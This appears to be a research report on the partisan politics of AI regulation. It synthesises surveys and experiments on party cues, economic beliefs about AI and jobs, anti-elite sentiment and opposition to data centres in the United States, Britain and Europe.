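Most people know little about how AI works, which gives them a reason to rely on someone they trust. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, and only about a quarter knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT rely on prediction. Voters who know this little can still form an opinion on AI rules by following their party's leaders. For that to happen, the leaders' position has to be clear, voters have to hear it, and they have to care more about their party than about any view they already hold.

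Researchers have shown this convincingly on other subjects by randomly varying what they tell people about the parties' positions. Ma and Miles (2025) described a hypothetical trade agreement to Americans and varied which party backed it. People were less supportive if their own party opposed the deal or the other party supported it. In an experiment, *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* found that corrections of false claims made vaccines seem less harmful only if the corrections came from someone in the respondent's own party.

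Few experiments have tested party cues on AI. The closest is *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), which studied 2,144 Americans between December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other party's side. A stronger version also showed Democrats a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with Trump, and showed Republicans one of him with Nancy Pelosi, a former Democratic Speaker of the House.

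Without any warning, participants' agreement with the false belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger message it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. The effect was similar in both parties. Participants who had read the stronger message wrote and argued more, so they were resisting rather than losing interest. Their general trust in AI chatbots also fell, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation. The experiment shows that a partisan claim about an AI product changes how people respond to it, but DiGiuseppe and Robison did not ask whether it changes views on AI's dangers or regulation.

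Battiston and colleagues measured views on policy after showing some participants an invented political statement about AI and automation that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Among people who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that by 6.7 points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who began with a positive view were more affected by the pessimistic statement, and those who began with a negative view by the optimistic one, so opinions moved closer together. The paper describes this as "politicizing AI", but no statement carried a party label. Arguments alone seem to narrow differences over AI, though the study did not test whether party labels widen them.

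*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment that varied whether Democratic or Republican candidates had used AI deceptively, then asked about AI regulation and a moratorium. This tests whether people excuse their own side. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a study that asks 600 to 800 people to reflect on their economic or cultural identity before answering questions about AI policy. Neither experiment varies what people are told about where Trump or leading Democrats stand on AI rules, so the case that people follow their party leaders on AI has to rest on the timing of real statements.

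### Trump's signals in autumn 2026

Trump's statements on AI that autumn were mixed. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

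The September remark was the clearest of these cues. Of the two polls on AI's speed compared earlier, YouGov (2026) conducted one in late spring and AP-NORC conducted the other ten days after the remark. The party gap was 17 points wider in the AP-NORC poll. Most of the difference came from Republicans, as one would expect if they were following Trump, but this is weak evidence because the polls differed in wording and recruitment. The leaders of several AI companies had also called for a slowdown that month, which Trump resisted, and it is impossible to tell which of these statements people had noticed.

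Republican support for regulation doesn't seem to have changed. The Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken three weeks after the "hoax" remark, found about as many Republicans in favour of stricter rules as other pollsters had found since March. If Trump's view were a strong cue, support should have fallen. Perhaps Republicans did not hear the remark, or did not connect a comment about human extinction with rules on chatbots or children's safety.

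### Mixed messages from Congress

Republican voters also heard conflicting views from other Republicans. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the party's leaders twice tried and failed to add preemption, a national ban on state AI rules, to bills that Congress had to pass. Trump then signed an executive order to pursue a light national policy. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) found Republicans in Congress divided over copyright and whether to hold platforms liable for harm to children. After a jury verdict against platforms in March, Senator Josh Hawley wanted Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors, while Representative Kat Cammack thought everyone was exaggerating the verdict's importance.

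Members of Congress now tend to divide by party on AI. In June 2026 the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 of them by their statements and bills for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% of either party took the view more common in the other party. Two years earlier, 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in the House had jointly endorsed 85 recommendations on AI. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told Mathur that Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term had "really set things back in Congress".

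Mathur calls her method subjective. It could class a member as "critical" of AI just for sponsoring a bill for more safeguards, so the count partly measures support for regulation, which divides the parties on most subjects. The count also can't show that members influenced voters. The gap in Congress is much wider than the gap among voters on most questions about AI, so if leaders are sending a message, their supporters have been slow to adopt it.

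Researchers have produced few counts of partisan language about AI. Battiston and colleagues found that AI did not feature prominently in parties' platforms or social media posts in Europe and the United States. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, cite a 2022 analysis by Shaikh and Moran, which found that left-leaning news outlets focused on the risks of facial recognition and right-leaning ones on security and on abuse by foreign governments. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes politicians of both parties using the language of a race with China, which Republicans often use to argue for less regulation. It doesn't count how often each party uses this language. Without such counts over time, nobody can say whether partisan talk about AI came before or after the change in public opinion.

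### Whether either party owns the issue

A party owns an issue when voters, including many who don't support the party, assume it will handle that issue better. No party owned AI in its early years. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that legislators could often agree because AI did not yet belong to any established area of policy. Sponsors could present a bill as a matter of insurance or technical standards and avoid subjects such as policing, on which the parties already had fixed positions. Agreement became harder as AI became linked to those subjects and lobbying grew more organised. The case studies covered only bills that became law, so they probably make early cooperation look easier than it was.

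Pollsters disagree on whether either party now has an advantage on AI. Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,074 likely voters in mid-September 2026 and described a "significant advantage" for Democrats. A week later, Labow reported, 23% of adults told AP-NORC that they trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job.

Part of the difference is probably due to who answered and what they could choose. Likely voters follow politics more closely than the average adult and tend to have firmer party loyalties. In the Fox News poll that Balara reported in April, nearly everyone picked one of the two parties, and many of AP-NORC's 39% would presumably have done the same if pressed.

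Rasmussen's result may also reflect the Democrats' general popularity at the time more than voters' views on AI. In the same week, Rasmussen had Democrats 8 points ahead in the midterm elections and ahead on national security. A party that is doing well generally will lead on many issues where voters don't usually prefer it.

Fewer Americans prefer one party over the other on AI than on other issues. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues*, a poll of 1,081 adult citizens in December 2025, found that 18% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 20% the Republicans. The combined share was 38%, compared with 74% on immigration, 67% on the economy and 48% on redistricting. A March 2026 NBC News poll, reported by The Washington Times (2026), also found that voters did not trust either party to deal with AI adequately. Trump's unpopularity on the issue has not helped the Democrats much. According to the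 Associated Press, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, nearly three times the share who preferred the Democrats.

Some Democratic strategists would like to change that. The polling firm Blue Rose Research tested messages about AI in its March survey. ITIF, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, pointed out in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the survey's last slide identified which of them "increases support for Democrats", and objected that the poll was really a messaging document. Whether or not its questions were fair, the poll shows that people close to the party think the issue can win votes.

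Elected Democrats are more hesitant. After Mathur asked members of Congress to check how she had classified them, she moved a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed", mostly because their staff objected that the members were not against AI. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told her that the large sums the AI industry was spending on the elections were bound to influence members. Some Democrats also worry about falling behind China.

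### How far climate change is a useful comparison

Climate change is the best-known American example of an issue that came to divide along party lines. In the late 1990s Democrats and Republicans gave Gallup similar answers on whether global warming had begun, but over the next decade they moved far apart. Krakoff and Fullerton found that the parties' language in Congress diverged too. They analysed floor speeches from 1987 to 2017 using word embeddings, a method that infers how speakers use a term from the words around it. Republicans increasingly used language that denied the problem, especially when they spoke of "global warming", while Democrats more consistently talked about solutions.

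As with climate, early cooperation on AI in Congress gave way to a partisan split. Climate opinion took years to change, so if AI follows the same path, the support most Republican voters now express for AI rules could still fade.

But the comparison with climate change fits badly in several ways. Republican politicians increasingly questioned whether global warming was a problem, whereas many of them accept that AI can do harm, particularly to children, and disagree about what to do. Hawley is a prominent Republican critic of the industry, and Trump alternated between dismissing the danger and accepting guardrails. The parties' positions on AI have also been less stable. Republicans were the more concerned party as late as 2023, and the two parties swapped places on confidence in government regulation of AI within two years. They did not trade positions on climate change when a new president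 took office. If Pew's pattern holds, a Democratic president could restore Democrats' confidence in federal AI regulation and reduce Republicans' without any change in the technology or the rules.

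## How beliefs about jobs and prices link AI to older political divides

People's beliefs about who will gain and who will lose economically from AI can also lead them to a political position on it. Someone who expects AI to replace workers may want less competition for the remaining jobs, and so favour limits on immigration. Someone who expects AI to make workers better at their jobs may prefer spending on training. Voters already associate Republicans with limits on immigration and Democrats with spending on education and benefits, so economic beliefs about AI can fit into an existing party divide.

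Earlier automation has been linked to views on trade and immigration. Wu (2022), in *Misattributed Blame*, used the 2016 American National Election Studies to show that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favour limits on immigration, even after allowing for the standard explanations of those views. Wu doubts that people can correctly identify the sources of their economic anxieties. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, argue that populist parties encouraged workers at risk of automation to blame trade and migration. They expect AI itself to be an easier target, because it threatens educated office workers as well as people in routine jobs, and because politicians have seen how populist parties gained from the backlash against trade.

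### Four theories of who gains and who loses

Borwein and colleagues surveyed 3,025 Americans and 3,031 Canadians from YouGov's panel between 16 and 27 November 2023. Everyone watched a short video about ChatGPT, read about a company that used generative AI, and predicted how the technology would affect the company's profits, demand for its products, product quality, prices, workers' skills, inequality within occupations, wages and employment. The team told some randomly chosen people about benefits to particular kinds of worker, but this made little difference to the answers.

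On average, people expected higher profits and better products but no fall in prices. Few expected wages or hiring to rise. To find out which of these beliefs go together, the team used latent class analysis, which infers hidden types of people from patterns in their answers.

An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose a public consists of two equally large types. Among pessimists, 80% say AI will replace workers and 80% say it will cut wages. Among optimists, 20% say each. Within each type, the two answers are unrelated. Half the public gives each answer, so if there were no types, a quarter would give both. The actual share is higher:

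0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34

Latent class analysis finds the type sizes and answer patterns most likely to have produced such surpluses. It then estimates the chance that each person belongs to each type. Someone who gave both gloomy answers has a 94% chance (0.32 / 0.34) of being a pessimist, while someone who gave only one is equally likely to be either type. Borwein and colleagues corrected their later comparisons for this uncertainty, which would otherwise make links with policy and voting look weaker than they are.

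The researcher has to choose the number of types. Borwein and colleagues chose four, partly because each additional type improved the fit by less. Their analysis covers the 5,027 people with complete answers.

| Type | Share | What they expect from AI | Who is more likely to belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | It replaces workers' skills, lowers wages, hiring and quality, and raises prices; only firms gain | Women, middle-aged, white and rural people, Canadians |
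| Complementers | 33.5% | It improves workers' skills and products, though prices rise and hiring falls | Men, younger, university-educated, Black and urban people |
| Uncertains | 17% | They do not know | Older women with low education and income |
| Skeptics | 12% | It makes little difference to anything | Few distinguishing traits |

Even the Complementers tend to expect less hiring and higher prices. They differ from the Substituters mainly over whether workers and consumers get something in return.

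### Delaying job loss or helping workers adapt

Respondents could choose up to three of ten government policies. Six are meant to prevent job losses: regulating AI, taxing automation, subsidising firms to protect jobs, restricting trade, and reducing high-skilled or low-skilled immigration. The other four help people cope with job losses through retraining, education, higher social spending or a basic income.

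Substituters were more likely than Complementers to choose taxing and regulating AI and reducing immigration, especially low-skilled immigration. Complementers were more likely to choose education and retraining. Contrary to the theory, Complementers were also keener to restrict trade, a policy one would expect from people who fear job losses.

All four types supported regulating AI and retraining workers more than anything else on the list. Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, a report on the same team's research, likewise found that retraining had the most support among party supporters, whatever their party, followed by greater regulatory oversight. So the types disagree most about what to add to these two measures, and a Substituter who wants lower immigration can want rules on AI just as a Complementer does.

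### How closely the types follow party

In the United States, Substituters and Skeptics were more likely than Complementers to say they had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 and less likely to say they had voted for Joe Biden. In Canada, Substituters were less likely than Complementers to have voted Liberal in 2021 and more likely to have voted for the New Democratic Party, a left-wing party with close ties to unions.

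Borwein and colleagues call these differences statistically significant, which means that chance alone is unlikely to explain them. In a survey this large, even a weak link can pass that test. Suppose the 2,485 Americans with complete answers split into types in the same proportions as the whole sample, giving about 832 Complementers and 932 Substituters. The margin of error on the difference in their Trump vote would be at most

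1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/832 + 0.5 × 0.5/932) ≈ 0.047

or just under 5 points, and somewhat more once non-voters and wrongly classified people are allowed for. If 40% of Complementers and 46% of Substituters had voted for Trump, the difference would be significant, but the correlation between type and vote would be only 0.06. In the imaginary divided country at the start of this report, the correlation between party and opinion was 0.61. A significant result alone can't distinguish a slight lean from a deep divide, and "leaned" is the word that Borwein and colleagues themselves use for the two types in the United States.

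Education may account for part of the lean, since complementers and Democrats are both more likely to have a degree. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) studied American workers in a large Gallup panel, where 57% of responses from Democrats and 30% from Republicans came from people with at least a college degree. At the end of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly. That gap disappeared when Bloom and Makridis compared people with similar education, industries and occupations, and they attribute it to where Democrats and Republicans work.

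The Canadian result is stronger evidence that beliefs about AI do not by themselves push people towards one party. Fear of replacement was associated with voting for a right-wing party in one country and a left-wing party in the other. The political effect of this fear seems to depend on which party has a ready explanation for lost jobs.

Parties could also use fear of immigration to promote AI. In *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) point to the Parti Québécois, a nationalist party in Quebec, which proposed filling labour shortages with automation and robots instead of immigrants. They warn that Republicans could adopt the same idea. Voters who want less immigration might then welcome machines if they replace foreign workers.

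### Trading jobs against prices

The same team also ran a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a scenario at once to measure how much each one changes people's judgement. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues gave about 6,000 Americans and Canadians scenarios in which either generative AI or offshoring (moving work abroad) had different effects on jobs and prices.

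Suppose, to take invented figures, that people rate a scenario 70 out of 100 when jobs grow and prices fall, 50 when jobs grow and prices rise, 50 when jobs shrink and prices fall, and 30 when jobs shrink and prices rise. The effect of prices is the average rating when they fall minus the average when they rise:

(70 + 50)/2 − (50 + 30)/2 = 20 points

The effect of jobs, calculated the same way, is also 20 points, so these people care equally about both. Because the features are combined at random, the averages separate the two effects, which an ordinary question about "AI and the economy" cannot do.

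In the real experiment, people were at least as sensitive to prices as to employment. A politician who attacks AI only over jobs would therefore miss at least half of what people care about. Lower prices could also win AI some support, but most people in the survey did not expect prices to fall.

Magistro and colleagues found that people preferred AI to offshoring. Democrats showed this preference most clearly, which the researchers describe as an emerging partisan divide. Republicans and Canadians gave more varied answers. In their 2024 summary, the researchers report that Democrats were generally optimistic about AI even when it displaced workers, while Republicans became more sceptical when it threatened employment. They describe these divides as "not yet entrenched".

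Magistro explains in *Mapping the Mindsets* (2026) that the conjoint result and the four types come from papers based on the same November 2023 survey, which also produced a third paper. The conjoint result therefore does not independently confirm the four types, and anything unusual about that sample or month would affect both findings.

### Whether political messages turn belief into a demand

Battiston and colleagues, whose experiment in the United States, Germany and Italy appeared in the previous section, provide an independent test of the step from economic belief to policy, and they registered their plan for it in advance. Among people who read no political statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24% expected it to increase them. (A survey of 38 European countries, *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, links this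 expectation to weaker trust in democracy.)

People's policy preferences only partly followed the message they read. If people simply matched policies to their beliefs, the pessimistic statement should have raised support for protecting workers and the optimistic one should have lowered it. Readers of the pessimistic statement were clearly more favourable to taxing firms that use robots than readers of the optimistic one, and the optimistic and balanced statements each raised support for innovation tax credits by 3 to 4 points. But all three statements, even the optimistic one, raised support for constraints on big technology firms, redistribution and education by similar small amounts. Reading about the issue at all seems to have increased support for these policies.

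Battiston and colleagues also gave people the chance to sign a real petition on Change.org, which could be optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Among those who read no statement, 45% said they would sign one. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 3 points and the balanced one lowered it by 3.5 points, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect. Only about 3% of the whole sample signed. Of those, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

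The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or by country. Some groups became more divided after reading a statement, including people over 65, people who were out of work and not studying, and workers whose jobs AI could most easily affect. When the team surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

These results count only partly against the claim by Borwein and colleagues that divisions over AI's economics are "primed for exploitation", because one short statement from an unnamed politician is much weaker than months of campaigning by a party. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model performing the main task of their occupation. The videos changed support for automation taxes and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution.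 The statements that Battiston and colleagues tested had no significant effect on how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. A threat to a person's own job may therefore move opinion more than an argument about the economy.

### Local politicians and their constituents

Beliefs about winners and losers also separate politicians from the people they represent. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents, again using latent class analysis. The politicians most often saw AI as complementing workers and favoured long-term measures. Citizens were more likely to expect AI to replace workers and preferred protection against short-term harm. The gap remained after adjustment for differences in the make-up of the two groups, so it can't be explained only by politicians being better educated or richer.

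Politicians in communities heavily affected by earlier automation were more doubtful that technology would bring economic benefits. If AI visibly displaces workers, politicians of any party in the affected places may move closer to their voters' views.

In regressions by Hatz and colleagues, Republican local officials in the US were less supportive of both taxing companies' use of robots and retraining people made unemployed by AI, by almost the same amount (coefficients of −0.30 and −0.28). This does not fit the pattern one would predict from the four types. If Republicans wanted protection and Democrats wanted adaptation, Republican officials should have been more supportive of a robot tax. Retraining may be popular with voters of both parties, but it costs public money, and elected Republicans have other reasons to object to that.

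### The parties have changed places since 2023

Borwein and colleagues conclude that divisions in the public's attitudes to AI "already exist". In late 2023 there was good reason to think Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, and Pew's polling that year also found this. By 2026 Democrats were more worried than Republicans about AI's effect on work.

Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported a June poll of 4,531 adults in which 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking jobs in their household, a gap of 14 points. Axios reported that in the Axios Harris poll earlier in the year, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. Bloom and Makridis also found that the gap widened over time. At the end of 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought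 it at least somewhat likely that technology or AI would eliminate their job within five years. In a revised version of the paper, they report that the gap was 4.2 points by the first quarter of 2026.

Borwein and colleagues asked a different question from all of these. A person can believe that AI generally replaces workers without worrying about anyone at home, and the 2023 study compared people by their 2020 vote. But a division whose direction can change this much in three years is hardly established.

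Democrats may have grown more worried because AI threatens more of their jobs. *AI labor politics* notes that AI adoption, unlike robot adoption, is associated with higher Democratic vote shares in many American counties. Bloom and Makridis also found Democrats in slightly more exposed occupations, scoring 0.459 against 0.433 for Republicans on an index of how far language models could affect each job. But the difference was similar in mid-2024, when the scores were 0.465 and 0.443, so a change in exposure can't explain why a gap in fear appeared only in 2026. The same exposure might have become more frightening as AI grew more capable. Party cues could also have caused the gap, since the Trump administration had by then allied itself with the large AI firms.

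Borwein and colleagues expect the alliance to reshape the party pattern they found, at least for a time, but think many Republican voters will still see AI as a threat to workers. They suggest Republican politicians may respond by directing those voters' anxiety towards immigration. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects Democrats to campaign against AI and large technology firms over jobs, and Republicans to defend the economic record and point to growth in blue-collar work.

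Democrats may have a modest advantage on AI and jobs. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reported that 40% of lower-wage workers polled thought Democrats were doing better at preparing workers for AI, while 30% thought Republicans were. That is a clearer lead than either party has on AI in general, probably because job training was a Democratic theme long before chatbots.

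It will be hard to tell whether voters choose a party that suits their economic beliefs or adopt the beliefs of the party they already support until a dataset follows these beliefs over time. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, no existing dataset does. The best test would be to repeat the 2023 questions several times. Magistro has a grant to do this, with four waves of about 2,000 Americans each over 18 months.

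### Economic worry and fear of catastrophe

People who expect AI to lower wages don't necessarily fear a disaster such as an AI system escaping human control. The studies by Borwein, Magistro and Battiston do not measure fear of losing control of AI, so they can't show whether that fear would lead Substituters to support AI safety rules.

Worries about AI do tend to go together. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation (2025)* combined eight concerns into one scale. They included AI threatening a person's job, a robot recommending cancer treatment, and AI-generated calls that trick people into giving up personal information. The scale's reliability, known as Cronbach's alpha, was 0.87. Alpha depends on the number of items and on how strongly they correlate on average, r:

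8r / (1 + 7r) = 0.87, which gives r ≈ 0.46

People who worried about one application of AI were fairly likely to worry about the others. But the scale covers particular uses of AI, and fear of fraud is closer to fear of unemployment than to fear of human extinction.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that general concern about AI and worry over job losses were both rising, but the increases could come from the same people or from different ones. Battiston and colleagues collected answers that could help settle this. Each participant wrote two arguments for or against political intervention, and the team sorted them into categories including job losses, security risks and harm to humanity. The team merged the categories into four for its main analysis and did not examine how often the same person raised both jobs and humanity's future.

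Party differences suggest that worry about AI's risks to society is at least partly separate from worry about jobs. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026) reported that 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats saw at least some risk to society from AI. At about the same time, Reuters found a 14-point gap between the parties on household jobs. The questions differ, and a low threshold such as "somewhat" risky tends to hide disagreement. Still, a campaigner who promotes safety testing as a way to protect jobs may be tying it to a subject on which the parties disagree more.

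## Distrust of elites as a separate source of opposition to AI

Some people oppose AI mainly because of who is building it. In *AI populism's warning shots* (April 2026), the technology writer Jasmine Sun called this attitude AI populism and defined it as seeing AI as both an ordinary technology and "an elite political project to be resisted."

On this account, AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires make AI and push it on an unwilling public so they can lay off workers and keep people under surveillance. They don't much care whether the tools are any good. Someone could find ChatGPT useful, or accept that driverless taxis are a bit safer, and still want to stop both because of the social change they represent.

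Sun sees this attitude behind several kinds of protest, including violence at the extreme. Residents block new data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, and artists hunt for colleagues who use AI. That April, attackers targeted Sam Altman's home twice within four days, and an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre woke to 13 gunshots and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Sun doesn't claim to know what motivated the attacks on Altman's home.

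Sun thinks anti-elite anger ran through American politics before AI and is now turning towards AI billionaires, especially among young people who hear that AI is the reason they can't find work. Most people have no say over the technology, so they use what power they have, such as turning up to oppose a planning application. Politicians then use AI to argue for things they already wanted. Senator Bernie Sanders cites it as a new reason to tax billionaires, and the Pentagon cites it as a reason to control private companies. Sun expects the conflict to end peacefully only through a "grand bargain" that answers the public's main fears and shares out the gains from AI, but does not know what the bargain would contain.

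Sun's essay also gives a different explanation. It quotes the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that people judge a new technology by what it does to their incomes. Hand-loom weavers resisted the power loom because it replaced them. If Frey is right, people may oppose AI because they expect it to lower their incomes, and their beliefs about elites would explain little more.

### The objection that there is no new worldview

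Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter *Blood in the Machine*, rejected Sun's account in May. In a passage quoted in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (2026), he argues that "AI populism" is just populism, because most people see AI as part of an already unfair economy that it is making more unfair, rather than as a plot by billionaires.

A more basic objection is that many opponents of AI are worried about their electricity bill, their job or a building site near their home, and have no theory about elites.

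To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask the same people how much they distrust elites, without mentioning AI, and how much they expect AI to harm them personally. If Sun is right, distrustful people should oppose AI even when they expect no harm from it. If Merchant is right, distrustful people should be just as hostile to other projects run by rich companies. If concrete complaints explain the opposition, distrust should make little difference among people who expect the same harm.

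Better still would be an experiment that described a planned building to randomly chosen people and varied whether it was a data centre or a warehouse, whether a technology billionaire or a public university owned it, and whether local electricity bills would rise. If the owner mattered more for the data centre than for the warehouse, that would support Sun over Merchant. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so the evidence comes from surveys that cover parts of the question.

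### Surveys of distrust and AI

In the most careful of these surveys, *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, König (2022) asked 1,115 people in Germany how they felt about six uses of AI in government, from routine paperwork to making decisions in place of politicians. Only routine paperwork scored above the midpoint of the scale.

König also measured how populist people's views of democracy were, based on how strongly they thought politics should carry out a single true will of the people as directly as possible. People with more populist views were less willing to let AI make decisions for politicians, but they were no more opposed to AI in public administration or as an adviser to politicians. For those two uses, general optimism about AI mattered most.

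König's results on populism are weaker evidence about distrust of elites than they seem, because he deliberately left such distrust out of his measure of populism. He measured discontent with politics separately and found that it made little difference. Where it did, people who were less satisfied with democracy were more open to AI replacing politicians. König points out that someone who thinks politicians serve only themselves might be glad to see them replaced, even by a machine. He also cites a 2021 IE University survey in which about half of Europeans approved of giving some parliamentary seats to an AI, although the proposal also meant fewer politicians, which may have been its appeal.

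Trust seems to work differently for attitudes to AI in general. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026), in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times. People with more political trust, especially trust in the EU, had more positive and fewer negative views of AI. The link was strong for lasting differences between people, which suggests that a settled outlook on institutions affects views of AI. That fits both Merchant's and Sun's accounts. The link could also mean that some people are more trusting about everything.

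Distrust is a weaker guide to whether people want rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found little link between trust and support for regulation. Seeing high risk in AI had a coefficient of 0.63, compared with 0.13 for high trust in technology firms. If people wanted rules mainly because they distrusted the companies, the coefficient for trust should be clearly negative. Distrust may still matter indirectly, by making people see more risk.

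The British survey mentioned earlier, which found that both Green and Reform voters wanted to rein in technology billionaires, comes closest to measuring anti-elite beliefs and worry about AI in the same people. In *The UK AI Compass*, Daniel Stone (2026) reports that 68% of British adults thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, while only 10% thought it would mainly benefit working and middle-class people. Stone sorted respondents into six groups by their attitudes to AI.

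| Group | Share of adults | Concerned about AI | Think the wealthiest will benefit most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% | 88% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% | 63% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% | 86% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 62% | 49% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 46% | 61% |
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 27% | 52% |

The correlation between the last two columns is about 0.75, but this overstates the link between the two beliefs. Averages hide the differences between people within each group. Stone also used people's views on who gains from AI to form the groups, which produced some of the correlation. Expecting the rich to gain most is also a much milder belief than thinking they are imposing AI on everyone else. Even among the Market Optimists, about half expected the wealthiest to benefit most.

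Stone's focus groups suggest that people don't neatly separate distrust of elites from complaints about concrete harms. Asked who would benefit from AI, a participant named Mira answered, "Not us. Just the billionaires." But when people described the harm AI did, they talked about insurance prices, a job application rejected before it was complete, and an 83-year-old father who couldn't read or write and struggled with his doctor's automated phone line. Someone who thinks an algorithm is overcharging them resents both the price and the company.

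### Fear for jobs and trust in democracy

Beliefs about AI could also cause distrust. Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs tested this in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*. They first analysed the answers of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. The answers were collected in April and May 2021, according to Tognetti (2026) in *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*. People who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the team adjusted for political views, attitudes to technology and personal background.

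Europeans as a whole leaned slightly towards pessimism about AI and jobs. Their average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, only 0.16 above the midpoint, although ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, which reports the figure, calls it "well above" the midpoint.

The team then ran two experiments, with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaced workers, and others about one in which it created jobs. Those who read about AI replacing workers reported more erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to get involved in decisions about AI. ScienceBlog describes the effect as "very large" but gives no figure. By convention, a large effect is at least 0.8 standard deviations, which would be surprising for such a short text.

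The experiment compared a bad future with a good one, so some of the difference may come from the good one raising people's trust. It also measured immediate reactions, which can be short-lived, as Battiston and colleagues found with the political statements in their study. Granulo said in LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) that people's beliefs might change if they heard that democratic choices can still shape AI's future.

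If fear for jobs lowers trust in democracy, a survey that finds distrust and opposition to AI in the same people can't show which came first. The experiments also give some reason to doubt that the anger will turn into a movement, since the gloomier scenario made people less willing to take part in politics.

*Artificial Debates* argues that an opportunistic party will campaign to ban AI, because a radical demand is easier to communicate than a moderate one and because nobody has made a good public case for the technology. It also claims that Britain's Alarmed Populists and Disengaged Traditionalists already agree and need only a party to join. But fewer than a third of the Disengaged Traditionalists have used AI, and Stone expects them to take an interest in it only when it visibly affects their lives.

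Evidence on mobilisation also goes against the prediction. Even the pessimistic statement that Battiston and colleagues tested did not make people more willing to sign a petition. They also cite a study by Borwein and others in which AI and automation did less than offshoring to win support for candidates who promised to protect workers.

### Data centres

Opposition to local data centres is the clearest example of a movement against AI that is growing in both parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in both of its 2026 surveys whether people would support or oppose new data centres in their area.

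| | Oppose, Feb–Mar | Oppose, June–July | Strongly oppose, Feb–Mar | Strongly oppose, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57% | 69% | 37% | 54% |
| Independents | 51% | 53% | 31% | 41% |
| Republicans | 39% | 54% | 24% | 36% |
| All adults | 49% | 61% | 31% | 44% |

Among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys, opposition rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). Because the same people answered both times, a different mix of respondents can't explain the rise. It came entirely from strong opposition, since the share who were "somewhat" opposed fell slightly, from 18% to 16%.

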